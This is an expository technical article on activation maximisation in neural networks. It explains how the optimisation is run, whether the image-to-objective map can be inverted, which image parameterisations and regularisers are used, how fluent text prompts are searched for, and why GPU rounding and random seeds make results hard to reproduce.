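# Feature visualisation by activation maximisation: whether it is deterministic, whether it can be inverted, and how its objective can be inferred

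## What activation maximisation does and what it would mean to invert it

Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation by optimisation, is a method for studying an artificial neural network. It searches for an input, usually an image, that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. Researchers use it because the numbers inside a trained network come without labels, and an image that makes one of them very high gives a first idea of what that number measures. One can then ask whether a second search would have produced the same image, and whether someone with only the image and the network could work out which part of the network the search had targeted.

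### Units, activations and directions

An image network takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for a colour image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer does something useful, such as identifying the object in a photograph. Activation maximisation starts after training and changes only the image, keeping the weights fixed.

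A unit is one computing element of the network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Most work on the method has studied convolutional networks, which apply each small set of weights at every position of the image. The outputs of one set form a channel, a map with one value per position. Researchers often treat a whole channel as a single unit, which requires reducing the map to one number. Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, take the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood of the map and then average these maxima. The feature response, written y(I) for an image I, is the list of the resulting numbers for all the units under study. For one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2015, y(I) has 512 entries.

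The search needs a target, and the target can be one unit or a mixture of several. An objective x is a list of weights, one per unit, scaled so that their squares add up to one. The score of an image under that objective is

x·y(I) = x₁y₁(I) + x₂y₂(I) + … + xₙyₙ(I).

Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 selects a single unit. Any other choice of weights selects a direction in the n-dimensional space of feature responses. Directions matter because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so a concept such as "car" may correspond to a combination of units rather than a single one.

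Finally, the search needs the gradient of the score with respect to the image. For each number in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, computes all of these rates in a single backward pass. A typical search starts from random noise and repeatedly adds a small multiple of the current gradient to the image.

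### The basic problem

In symbols, activation maximisation looks for

I* = arg max x·y(I),

where I ranges over some set of permitted images. The restriction is necessary, since otherwise a search could often raise the score for ever by making the pixels more extreme. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, fixed the overall length of the image vector. With that constraint, a unit in the first layer has an exact solution. Such a unit computes a weighted sum w·I before any nonlinearity, and the best image of a given length is proportional to w, so the picture is simply the unit's own weights displayed as an image. No formula of this kind covers deeper layers. There the search climbs to a local maximum, an image that no small change improves, and nothing guarantees that a distant image would not score higher.

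Erhan and colleagues argued that the pattern a unit responds to most is a good first approximation of what the unit does. The older alternative is to search a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that if the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, nobody can tell whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. An optimised image should contain only what raised the activation. However, it is an extreme case, and can lie far outside anything the network processes in normal use. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) reports that optimisation raised the activation of one feature in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation.

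### From single units to learned features

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, as Nguyen and colleagues recount, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular position and angle. In their 2009 report, Erhan and colleagues applied the search for a preferred stimulus to artificial networks and named the method. Their networks, small by later standards, were trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images. The patterns they found for some third-layer units looked like digits or corners. They started each search from nine random images and, to their surprise, mostly obtained the same pattern. With 20 × 20 patches, the search no longer settled on a single optimum.

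Larger classifiers trained on photographs posed a different problem. For the "bell pepper" output of one such classifier, CaffeNet, a plain search produced fine-grained noise that the network labelled a bell pepper but no person would recognise. The methods of 2015 to 2017 therefore steered the search towards natural-looking images by penalising noise, shifting the image at random between steps, or using a separate generator network to produce the image. The DeepDream pictures of 2015 came from the same procedure applied to a whole layer at once. Much later work builds on the 2017 version by Chris Olah and colleagues, whose software library Lucid also supplied the score functions that Reinbold and Westermann set out to invert.

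Recent papers mostly apply the method to directions. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) examined concept vectors in the classifier ResNet50. A concept vector is the direction that a simple linear classifier learns in order to separate the activations of images with a concept from those of images without it. The optimised image for the "car" vector also contained road and vegetation. The linear classifiers' accuracy, which averaged 81% over 148 concepts, could not have revealed this, because vectors trained without a single example of the concept still reached 74%.

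Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained one on the classifier ResNet-18 and ran the search on a feature associated with golf balls. The search started from noise and produced circular shapes first, then the dimpled texture. Flovik's encoder is linear, so each feature is a weighted combination of the layer's 512 units plus a constant, which makes it an objective x in the sense above, up to scale. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared such features with raw channels. One raw channel gave a jumble of eyes, paws and feathers, while one autoencoder feature gave a human figure from several starting points. They judged a small number of features by eye, so the comparison is suggestive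 at most. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses the same technique to visualise the autoencoder features of a network for images of patients' neurons.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that activation maximisation seeks the peak of a distribution over images, where an image may look different from typical samples. They prefer to draw samples from a diffusion model.

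### Three maps that are easy to confuse

The network maps an image I to activations y(I), and this map usually loses information. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, while the GoogLeNet layer mentioned above has 512 channels. Any continuous function from the larger space to the smaller one must map some different images to the same feature response.

With the network held fixed, the visualisation map x ↦ I* takes each objective x to an image I*. It is deterministic if it always returns the same image for the same objective. It is injective if it never takes two different objectives to the same image. Reinbold and Westermann observe that the map need not have either property. If the search involves random steps, the map takes each objective to a distribution over images instead of a single image.

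Another map appears in arguments about whether these pictures explain anything. It does not fix the network, and it sends every function that a unit might compute to the image at which that function peaks. This map is many-to-one. For an image of one pixel with brightness b between 0 and 1, the functions b and b² both peak at b = 1, and so does a function that stays at zero until b = 0.99 and then rises sharply. All three therefore give the same picture, a white pixel. The visualisation map may still be invertible, because someone who already has the network needs to recover only the weights in x, which for the GoogLeNet layer means 511 free numbers rather than an arbitrary function.

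The visualisation map can send different objectives to the same image even when the network is injective. Suppose the network simply copies a two-pixel image, y(I) = I, and each pixel ranges from 0 to 1. The objectives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) each score highest when both pixels are fully bright, so they produce the same image. Visualisation can also be non-deterministic. Under the objective (1, 0), the second pixel has no effect on the score, so a gradient search leaves it at its random starting value.

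The implication also fails in the other direction, because different objectives can have different best images even when the network is not injective. Suppose a network reads three pixels, which may now take negative values, and outputs only the first two, and the image vector must have length one. The network gives the same response to (a, b, c) and (a, b, −c), so it is not injective. The best image for a unit-length objective (x₁, x₂) is (x₁, x₂, 0), so each of these objectives has a different best image.

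### The inverse problem

Reinbold and Westermann posed the problem of inverting the visualisation map, which takes an objective x to the image I* that activation maximisation produces for it. The task is to find x given I*, the network and the form of the score.

Feeding the image back into the network to see which units respond does not reliably identify the unit it was optimised for, because an image that excites one unit usually excites others. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" output is likely to strongly activate the output for another antelope, "impala", and that a unit the search did not target can end up with a higher activation than the target. In Reinbold and Westermann's experiments on GoogLeNet, the feature response of an optimised image was about 45 degrees away from the objective used to produce it.

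They also had a reason to describe an image by its objective rather than by its activations. A picture of stripes may excite a stripe detector and a cross detector equally, but a picture with crosses in it would excite the cross detector more. The stripes should therefore count as representing only the stripe detector, because no other picture could excite that unit more. In the longer term, they hoped to compare networks by taking an image optimised for a unit in one network and asking which objective in a second network would have led to it. They conceded that an image optimal for one network will not generally be optimal for another, and their method needs an image close to an optimum.

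How much of the objective can be recovered from an image depends on whether the visualisation map is deterministic and whether it is injective. If it is both, every image it can return has exactly one objective behind it. If it is deterministic but not injective, some images could have come from several objectives, and no further analysis of the image and the network can narrow that set. A random search that returns a different image on every run still permits exact recovery, so long as no image can arise from two objectives. Where the possible outputs of different objectives overlap, the objective can only be inferred probabilistically, so Reinbold and Westermann define the inverse as the objective under which the observed image is most likely.

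### Reconstructing an image from its activations

In this literature, "inversion" more often means searching for an image that produces a given feature response y*. This is called activation inversion, feature inversion or code inversion.

| Problem | Given | Sought |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | objective x | image with the highest x·y(I) |
| Activation inversion | feature response y* | image with y(I) as close as possible to y* |
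| Recovering the objective | optimised image I* | objective x that the search used |

The usual criterion for activation inversion is the squared distance ‖y(I) − y*‖². *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012) describes the inversion problem for HOG, a hand-designed summary of the edges in an image that predates current networks. Many images share the same HOG summary, so no formula can recover the original from it. A plain gradient search also gave poor results. *Readout Representation* (2025) accounts for this ambiguity by defining the answer as the set of all inputs that minimise the distance.

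Activation inversion minimises ‖y(I) − y*‖². Expanding the square shows that this is equivalent to maximising y*·y(I) − ½‖y(I)‖². The first term is, apart from scale, the activation maximisation objective for the direction y*, and the second penalises large responses. Activation inversion therefore stops at a target response, while activation maximisation increases the response along y* as far as the permitted images allow.

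Papers often mention the two methods together because they are so close. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) treats both as ways of inverting the network function. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), the step described as feature visualisation is activation inversion with a shifted target. It takes a photograph's feature vector, adds 100 times a direction derived from a text, and searches for an image whose features match the sum.

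Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, used both techniques on networks that classify tissue samples. They made one set of images by maximising the score of a tissue class, and another by averaging the recorded activations of similar samples and reconstructing an image from each average. Both searches started from random images and ran for 8,192 steps. Four pathologists then named the tissue in these images and in real scans. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for real scans, 0.58 for the reconstructions and 0.31 for the maximised images. Matching recorded activations may keep an image closer to real tissue, but the comparison does not isolate the cause, because the reconstructions used a middle layer and the maximised images used the last one.

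Neither technique recovers an objective. Activation inversion takes the activations of an optimised image and returns another image with much the same activations, which leaves x unknown.

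## How the search for a strongly activating input is run

Every run of activation maximisation starts from an objective x and an image parameterisation. The parameterisation consists of the numbers z that the search adjusts and a rule g that turns them into an image I = g(z). In the simplest parameterisation, the search adjusts the pixels directly.

### One run from start to finish

A run usually begins by filling z with random values, which gives an image of faint noise. It then repeats five steps:

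1. Turn the numbers into an image, I = g(z).
2. Apply a small random transformation τ to the image, such as a shift by a few pixels.
3. Pass the transformed image through the network and compute the score x·y(τ(I)).
4. Backpropagate to find the gradient of the score with respect to z.
5. Move z a small distance along the gradient.

In symbols, the update at step t is

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + η ∂/∂z [x·y(τₜ(g(zₜ)))],

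where η is the step size and τₜ is the transformation drawn for that step. After N steps the search returns the untransformed image I* = g(z_N). Nguyen and colleagues describe two common stopping rules, a fixed number of steps and a target level of activation.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, published a configuration that many later papers adopted or modified. They ran Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each adjustable number, for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran much the same loop for 1,000 steps on three convolutional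 classifiers and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them in every layer.

There is no obviously right number of steps. Olah and colleagues found that a plain gradient search kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it had slowed down without converging. The image a run returns may therefore still be some way from a local maximum.

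### What the search maximises

In a convolutional network, let a_c(p) be the activation of channel c at position p. The usual targets are:

| Target | Score |
|---|---|
| Single neuron | a_c(p) at one position |
| Whole channel | a_c(p) summed over all positions |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | a_c(p)² summed over all channels and positions |
| Class score, or logit | the last layer's output for the class, before the softmax |
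| Class probability | the same output after the softmax |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | a weighted combination of a layer's activations |

A neuron at one position responds to only part of the image, so the pattern that activates it appears in one place. The channel score increases wherever the pattern appears, so the optimised image often repeats it from edge to edge. Olah and colleagues used the channel score for most of their pictures. They also added scores together. For example, combining a unit for black-and-white images with a unit for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. Some searches multiply the score by a power of the cosine of the angle between x and y(I), which penalises images that also activate other units.

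The layer score is a sum of squared activations and has no fixed objective x. Its gradient is 2 Σ a_c(p) ∂a_c(p), so each step strengthens every activation in proportion to its current value, and the search amplifies whatever the starting image already excites.

For the output of a classifier there is a choice between the logit and the probability. The softmax function converts the logits l₁, …, lₙ into probabilities:

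pₖ = exp(lₖ) / (exp(lₖ) + Σ_{j≠k} exp(lⱼ)).

Zhu and Cangelosi point out that pₖ can be high either because lₖ is large or because the other terms in the denominator are small. Suppose there are three classes and the starting image gives each a logit of 2, and so a probability of 1/3. An image that raises the target's logit to 5 and the other two to 4 gives the target a probability of 0.58. An image that leaves the target's logit at 2 and lowers the others to −2 gives the target a probability of 0.96. A search that maximises the probability would favour the latter image, although it contains no more evidence for the target class than the starting image did.

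Olah and colleagues found that maximising logits gave better-looking pictures than maximising probabilities. The standard explanation, which they mention, is that a class's probability can be raised by suppressing the other classes, but they suggest that the softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. The slope of the probability pₖ with respect to the logit lₖ is pₖ(1 − pₖ), which is close to zero at the start of a search when the network has a thousand classes. They also tried a reformulation meant to ease this difficulty and saw no improvement, which counts somewhat against their suggestion.

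Nguyen and colleagues defend the softmax for a different reason, because maximising one unit's activation can activate a similar unit even more, as with the two antelope classes. Applying the softmax across a layer favours images that activate only the target unit, so the image should contain only what is specific to that unit. The softmax probability is therefore better than the logit for finding what distinguishes a unit from similar ones, but the logit is better for finding what activates it.

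With a linear encoder such as Flovik's, a sparse-autoencoder feature can be maximised like any other direction. Other encoders keep only the K largest features and set the rest to zero. If the target feature is set to zero at the start, its gradient is also zero, so the search cannot begin unless it maximises the feature's value from before this step.

Autoencoder features seem to make better targets than raw units in some networks but not in others. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) maximised the sum of the six raw units or autoencoder features that contributed most to a classifier's prediction, then tested whether the resulting image preserved what had driven the prediction. On a vision transformer, top-1 accuracy in this test was 0.11 with raw units and 0.99 with autoencoder features. On the convolutional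 network ResNet-50, it was 0.92 with raw units and 0.83 with autoencoder features.

### The simplest case: a linear unit

The exact solution for a first-layer unit, which computes w·I, follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

w·I ≤ ‖w‖ ‖I‖,

with equality only when I points in the same direction as w. If the length of I is fixed at 1, the highest possible score is therefore ‖w‖, and the only image that reaches it is I* = w/‖w‖. For two pixels and w = (3, 4), the optimised image is (0.6, 0.8) and its score is 5.

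Without the limit on length, the score has no maximum, because the image c·w scores c‖w‖², which grows without bound as c grows. The gradient equals w at every image, so each step of a gradient search adds ηw to the image and η‖w‖² to the score, no matter how long the search runs.

Even for a unit this simple, the optimised image depends on which images are permitted as well as on the unit. If each pixel must instead lie between 0 and 1, the best image has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative, so the image no longer shows the ratio of 3 to 4.

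### Why an unrestricted search returns noise

Limiting the input's length or pixel range ensures that a maximum exists, but for deep networks it does not make the picture recognisable. A search on raw pixels typically ends in high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next, like those for CaffeNet's "bell pepper".

Olah and colleagues trace part of the problem to layers that move across the image in strides of more than one pixel. In a one-dimensional layer with three-pixel windows starting at every second pixel, the windows cover pixels 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 and so on. Every even pixel away from the border therefore lies in two windows, and every odd pixel in one. If all the weights are 1 and all the outputs count equally, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1 across these pixels, and each step adds a little of this striped pattern to the image. In two dimensions the same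 effect produces a checkerboard. Pooling layers, which summarise small neighbourhoods, cause it too.

The number of pixels also matters. Changing every pixel by a tiny amount δ in the direction of its gradient gᵢ raises the score by about δ Σ|gᵢ|, and this sum has about 150,000 terms for a colour image of ordinary size. Changes too small to form a visible shape can therefore add up to a large increase in activation. Adversarial examples, which are images altered almost imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels them, rely on the same effect. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the patterns form.

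All the remedies restrict or redirect the search, from mild penalties to methods that rely heavily on real photographs. The stronger remedies contribute more to the final picture.

### Penalties and random transformations

The search subtracts a penalty R(I) from the score and maximises x·y(I) − R(I). The total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so noise increases it. Other penalties increase directly with the image's energy at high frequencies. One can also interpret a penalty as an assumption, made before the search begins, about which images are probable.

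For a linear unit, the effect of a frequency penalty can be calculated exactly. Let w_f and I_f be the components of the unit's weights and of the image at frequency f, and let the penalty at that frequency be ½q_f I_f². The search then maximises w_f I_f − ½q_f I_f² at each frequency, which gives I_f = w_f/q_f. The optimised image is therefore the unit's weights passed through a fixed filter. If q_f is a hundred times larger for fine stripes than for broad ones, and the unit weights both equally, the fine stripes in the image are a hundred times fainter. Because the penalty makes the image smooth, a lack of fine detail is not evidence that the unit ignores it.

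Instead of subtracting a penalty, a program can blur the image slightly before each update:

Iₜ₊₁ = r(Iₜ) + η ∂(x·y)/∂I.

Nguyen and colleagues note that this form is more flexible because the operation r need not be differentiable. Olah and colleagues show that ordinary blurring is equivalent to a penalty on each frequency. Blurring weakens real edges along with the noise, and a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, only partly solves this problem.

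With random transformations, the search instead maximises an image's average score over many slightly altered versions. For a linear unit, the average score over random shifts (jitter) equals the score that the average of the shifted weights would give, so jitter in effect blurs the weights. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1, for example, a one-pixel shift reverses every sign, so the average of the shifted and unshifted weights is zero and drawing the pattern does not raise the average score. Random rotation and scaling likewise suppress patterns that depend on an exact angle or size. The final picture contains only patterns that tolerate the transformations, so if a unit depends on exact position or angle, the picture will not reveal that dependence.

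Penalties and transformations mostly repair local properties such as noise and colour. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a picture for "bell pepper" may still contain several scattered pieces of pepper. Adding another piece of shiny green skin raises the score more easily than arranging the existing pieces into a whole pepper. Such a picture doesn't show whether the network has learned the shape of the whole vegetable. Other methods try to improve the overall composition by starting from an average of real images or by concentrating changes near the centre, so the resulting layout is partly due to that choice.

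### Searching in Fourier space

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and with a Fourier parameterisation the search adjusts the coefficients of these waves. Natural images contain much more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, so Olah and colleagues scaled the coefficients so that all frequencies have equal energy over natural images.

The scaling changes how fast each frequency develops. Suppose the image's component at frequency f is s_f z_f, where z_f is the coefficient being optimised and s_f is its scale. A linear unit with weight w_f at that frequency has gradient s_f w_f with respect to z_f, so one plain gradient step of size η changes the image's component by η s_f² w_f. If s_f is proportional to 1/f, a component at ten times the frequency grows a hundred times more slowly for equal weights. Adam narrows this gap because it rescales each coefficient's step.

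Colours need similar treatment, since red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured this correlation in the training images, then used a matrix factorisation called the Cholesky decomposition to replace the three colour values with three uncorrelated numbers.

Both changes alter the path the search takes, and therefore which local maximum it approaches, but the available images and the local maxima among them stay the same. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the parameterisation only speeds up the search or also regularises it, although it did seem to reduce high-frequency patterns when every other remedy was switched off. If a run stops early, the broad shapes and photographic colour balance come partly from the parameterisation, because fine detail has had less time to develop.

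Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that this approach failed on newer networks. They used it to visualise all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and compared the images' average frequency content with that of real photographs. The optimised images had far more energy at high frequencies, a difference they did not see in older networks such as VGG.

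Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over a set of natural photographs and adjusts only the phases, which halves the number of adjustable values. They chose to adjust the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. A run takes 256 steps and uses two transformations: a random crop, covering about a quarter of the image on average, and a little added noise.

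If the unit is linear and the constraint fixes the magnitude at each frequency f to r_f, the score is, up to a constant, the sum over frequencies of |w_f| r_f cos(φ_f − θ_f), where φ_f is the phase of the image and |w_f| and θ_f are the magnitude and phase of the weights. The sum is highest when every φ_f equals θ_f, so the optimised image has the phases of the weights and the magnitudes of an average photograph. The unit determines where edges and shapes appear, but the balance between coarse and fine detail comes entirely from the photographs, so a unit's preference for an unusual texture may not show.

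Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the earlier Fourier method on 500 classes for each of three networks. For images optimised on the network ResNetV2, six other classifiers recognised the intended class in between 82% and 97% of the MACO images and between 20% and 64% of the Fourier images. In another study, 174 people tried to predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more. Those who had seen MACO images did better than those who had seen Fourier images. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people shown no visualisations.

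More natural pictures produced lower activations. On the transformer FlexiViT, MACO images reached an average logit of about 5. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crop and the noise, the average rose to 11.7, but the images became less like real photographs. They also warn that an image may need unnatural frequencies to reveal a misleading cue that a network relies on.

Zhu and Cangelosi used the Fourier parameterisation without fixed magnitudes and obtained clear, repeated motifs from the convolutional network MobileNet but diffuse pictures from a vision transformer. They attributed the difference to how transformers process images, but some of it could arise because this parameterisation works poorly with transformers.

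Fixed magnitudes do not always help. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a real photograph and changes it to strengthen a chosen feature. It takes MACO's magnitudes from the original photograph. On the older network InceptionV1, this gave slightly noisier pictures with less contrast than the Fourier parameterisation did. The paper attributes this to an overly tight constraint.

### Image generators and statistics from photographs

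A more restrictive approach searches among the outputs of a trained image generator. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image. Its training taught it to reconstruct photographs from the activations of one CaffeNet layer, with an additional reward for realism. The search adjusts the code,

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + η ∂(x·y(G(hₜ)))/∂h,

where G is the generator, and backpropagation runs through both networks. A penalty on h keeps the code within a sensible range.

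Small changes to the code alter the image coherently, so these pictures show whole objects in realistic colours. However, a complete bell pepper may appear because the classifier responds to complete peppers, or because the generator rarely produces anything else. The unit's activation determines which of the generator's possible images is chosen, but the generator supplies the lighting, the background and probably much of the composition. Fel and colleagues avoided generators because the two contributions cannot be separated in the finished picture.

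*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximising the activation with a search for an image whose activations are distributed like those of 50 reference images, in each channel of several layers. For a class, the reference images are random training photographs of that class, and for an inner unit they are the image patches that activate it most.

VITAL compares distributions by sorting each channel's values from smallest to largest, for the generated image and for the references, and averaging the sorted lists of the references. The loss is the squared difference between values of equal rank, so a value's position in the image does not matter. If the generated image repeats a dog's eye thirty times, the eye channel has too many high values, and minimising the loss lowers the excess ones. For inner units, the method also weights each activation by an estimate of its relevance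 to the target, so a channel for grass gets little weight when the target responds to a bird's beak.

ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the Fourier method. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised the class in 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's, 6.7% of the Fourier method's and 69.1% of real photographs. VITAL also did best in a study with 58 participants. The figure for MACO is far below the recognition rates that Fel and colleagues reported, but the two papers used different networks and image sizes, and such percentages depend as much on the set-up as on the method. Görgün and colleagues also ran the Fourier method with MACO's two transformations instead of its own longer list, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

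More surprisingly, they found that on 90 inner units of ResNet-50, the Fourier and MACO images activated their target units less, on average, than the 50 real images that activated those units most. The constraints in these searches evidently reduced activation by more than the optimisation increased it. VITAL's images activated the units slightly more than the real ones did.

A VITAL picture takes its colours, textures and typical surroundings from the reference photographs, as interpreted by the network's layers. For a class on ResNet-50, the standard version matches activations only in layers before the final classification layer. The weights that define the class score are not part of the loss, so the class influences the search only through the choice of photographs. The picture shows how the network represents typical members of the class, which may include features that the class score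 ignores. Adding the relevance weights for the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, removed much of the picture and left mainly the cap. Görgün and colleagues consider this version more faithful to the classifier but harder for people to interpret. They also report failures with complex scenes, and a loss of local structure that gave a Persian cat an unrealistic shape.

### Searching over text

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The update formula changes an input in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, so it does not apply to tokens, which have no values in between. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and early attempts adjusted these numbers freely. The resulting embedding generally matched no real token, and replacing it with the nearest token's could lose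 the activation.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use the gradient only to suggest replacements. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

f(t) − λ H(t),

where f(t) is the activation for the text t and H(t) is its average cross-entropy. Cross-entropy measures how unlikely a language model finds each successive token, so a low value usually indicates fluent text. The weight λ sets the importance of fluency.

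EPO maintains eight texts, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the score at each position in a text. The algorithm shortlists 512 tokens per position and creates 32 variants of each text, each with one token replaced by a random one from the shortlist. It runs the model on all 256 variants and keeps the best one for each λ. A search that replaces one token at a time easily gets stuck, so every 30 rounds the algorithm discards all but one text and continues from that one. A run of 300 rounds on texts of 12 tokens took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

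Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on the language model Pythia-12B. One neuron responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and the search found that it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple". At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average for ordinary text of that length, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of training text. The highest activation varied widely between runs, from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 random starts. For random directions in the model's activations, the search lost its advantage once the text had to be reasonably fluent, and a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better.

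The fluency term plays the same role for text as an image prior does for pictures. The grammar and plausible wording of the result come largely from the language model that computes H(t), while the tokens whose replacement would lower the activation are due to the unit.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested EPO on 205 sparse-autoencoder features from two families of language models, Gemma and Llama. It counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing. EPO's texts activated the feature more strongly than the strongest example from the training text for 95.1% of the features. They also activated it more strongly than prompts written by GPT-4o for 97.3%, although GPT-4o was given a description of each feature and its strongest examples.

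They also tried to help the search escape local maxima. The search can get stuck when, for example, an important word consists of two tokens and replacing either one alone makes the text worse, even though replacing both would improve it. Every 15 rounds, their variant of EPO freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a random selection of the others, and a second language model rewrites the rest. This variant reached a higher activation than standard EPO on 60% of the features and a lower one on 37%. Graham and colleagues report that EPO still often gets stuck, even with random restarts.

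## Why repeated runs can return different images

Two runs of activation maximisation for the same unit may return different images because the program did not repeat the same calculation, for example because each run started from different noise. The objective may also have several local maxima, and the runs may have ended at different ones. Fixing every random choice makes the program repeat the same calculation, but it does not remove the other local maxima. The visualisation map is then deterministic only for the chosen seed, the number that initialises a random number generator, and another seed might give a different image.

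### What can differ between two runs

Five things can change the outcome of a search even though the network and the objective stay the same:

| What differs | Effect on the search | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | The climb begins somewhere else | Save the image, or fix the seed |
| Random transformations | Each step follows a different gradient | Fix the seed and the order of the random draws |
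| Optimiser's internal state | The same gradient leads to a different step | Begin every run afresh, or save the state with the image |
| Stopping time | The run ends at another point on its path | Use a fixed number of steps |
| Order of floating-point additions | The gradient changes in its last digits | Use repeatable routines on the same hardware and software |

Random transformations keep the image moving even when the search has nearly finished. At the image with the highest average score, the gradients for the different shifts and rotations average to zero, but each step uses only one of them, which is rarely zero itself. With a fixed step size, the image therefore wanders around the best one, and the version a run returns depends on the last few random draws. In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's work on diffusion models, the program could also add new random noise to the image at every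 step.

The internal state matters for optimisers such as Adam, which keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. At the first step of a new run, these averages contain only the current gradient, so Adam changes every adjustable number by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. Restarting Adam on a nearly finished image at a learning rate of 0.05 moves almost every number by about 0.05. This is one reason an optimised image can drift when someone optimises it again.

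Erhan and colleagues continued each search until the activation was barely rising. With a rule like this, runs from different starting images usually take different numbers of steps.

### Rounding on graphics processors

Fixing the seed often does not reproduce an image exactly, because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A white paper by the graphics processor maker NVIDIA includes an example in ordinary single precision, where adding the same three numbers in two different orders gives results of about 11 that differ by about a millionth.

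Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel threads. In an atomic addition, each thread adds its part to a shared total when it is ready, so the order can change from run to run. According to an older version of its documentation, the software library PyTorch used atomic additions for the gradients of interpolation and of many forms of pooling, padding and sampling. Rotating, rescaling and padding the image typically involve these operations, so the usual random transformations can make a run unrepeatable even if every random draw is the same.

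The setting *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* makes PyTorch use repeatable routines where they exist. Its manual page lists convolutions among the operations that become repeatable. The gradients of bilinear interpolation, reflection padding and grid sampling have no repeatable routine on a GPU, so the program stops with an error. Someone who needs exact repetition would have to replace these operations or run the search on a CPU.

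Some of the variation comes from lower-level software such as cuDNN, the NVIDIA library that performs many of these calculations. The *Odds and Ends* section of its manual guarantees identical results for most routines on processors of the same architecture. The exceptions include one algorithm for the gradient of a convolution with respect to its input and the routine for the gradient of max pooling. Activation maximisation may need both to calculate the gradient of the score with respect to the image. No routine is guaranteed to give identical results across different architectures.

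PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) explains that cuDNN can time several convolution algorithms and keep the fastest, so small differences in timing can change which one a program uses. Vision transformers have a similar problem. They use attention to combine information from different image patches, and by default the fast routines for attention can compute different gradients from one run to the next. Even with the same seed, PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or between CPUs and GPUs. NVIDIA offers a summation method that gives identical results on different GPUs, but computing a network's gradient involves many other operations.

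### An objective with two peaks

Suppose an image is a single number between 0 and 10, and its score rises to a peak of height 5 at 2, falls to a valley at 4, rises to a peak of height 6 at 7 and then falls again. A search that takes small uphill steps ends at 2 if it starts below 4, and at 7 if it starts above 4. If the starting point is uniformly random, the search ends at the lower peak 40% of the time.

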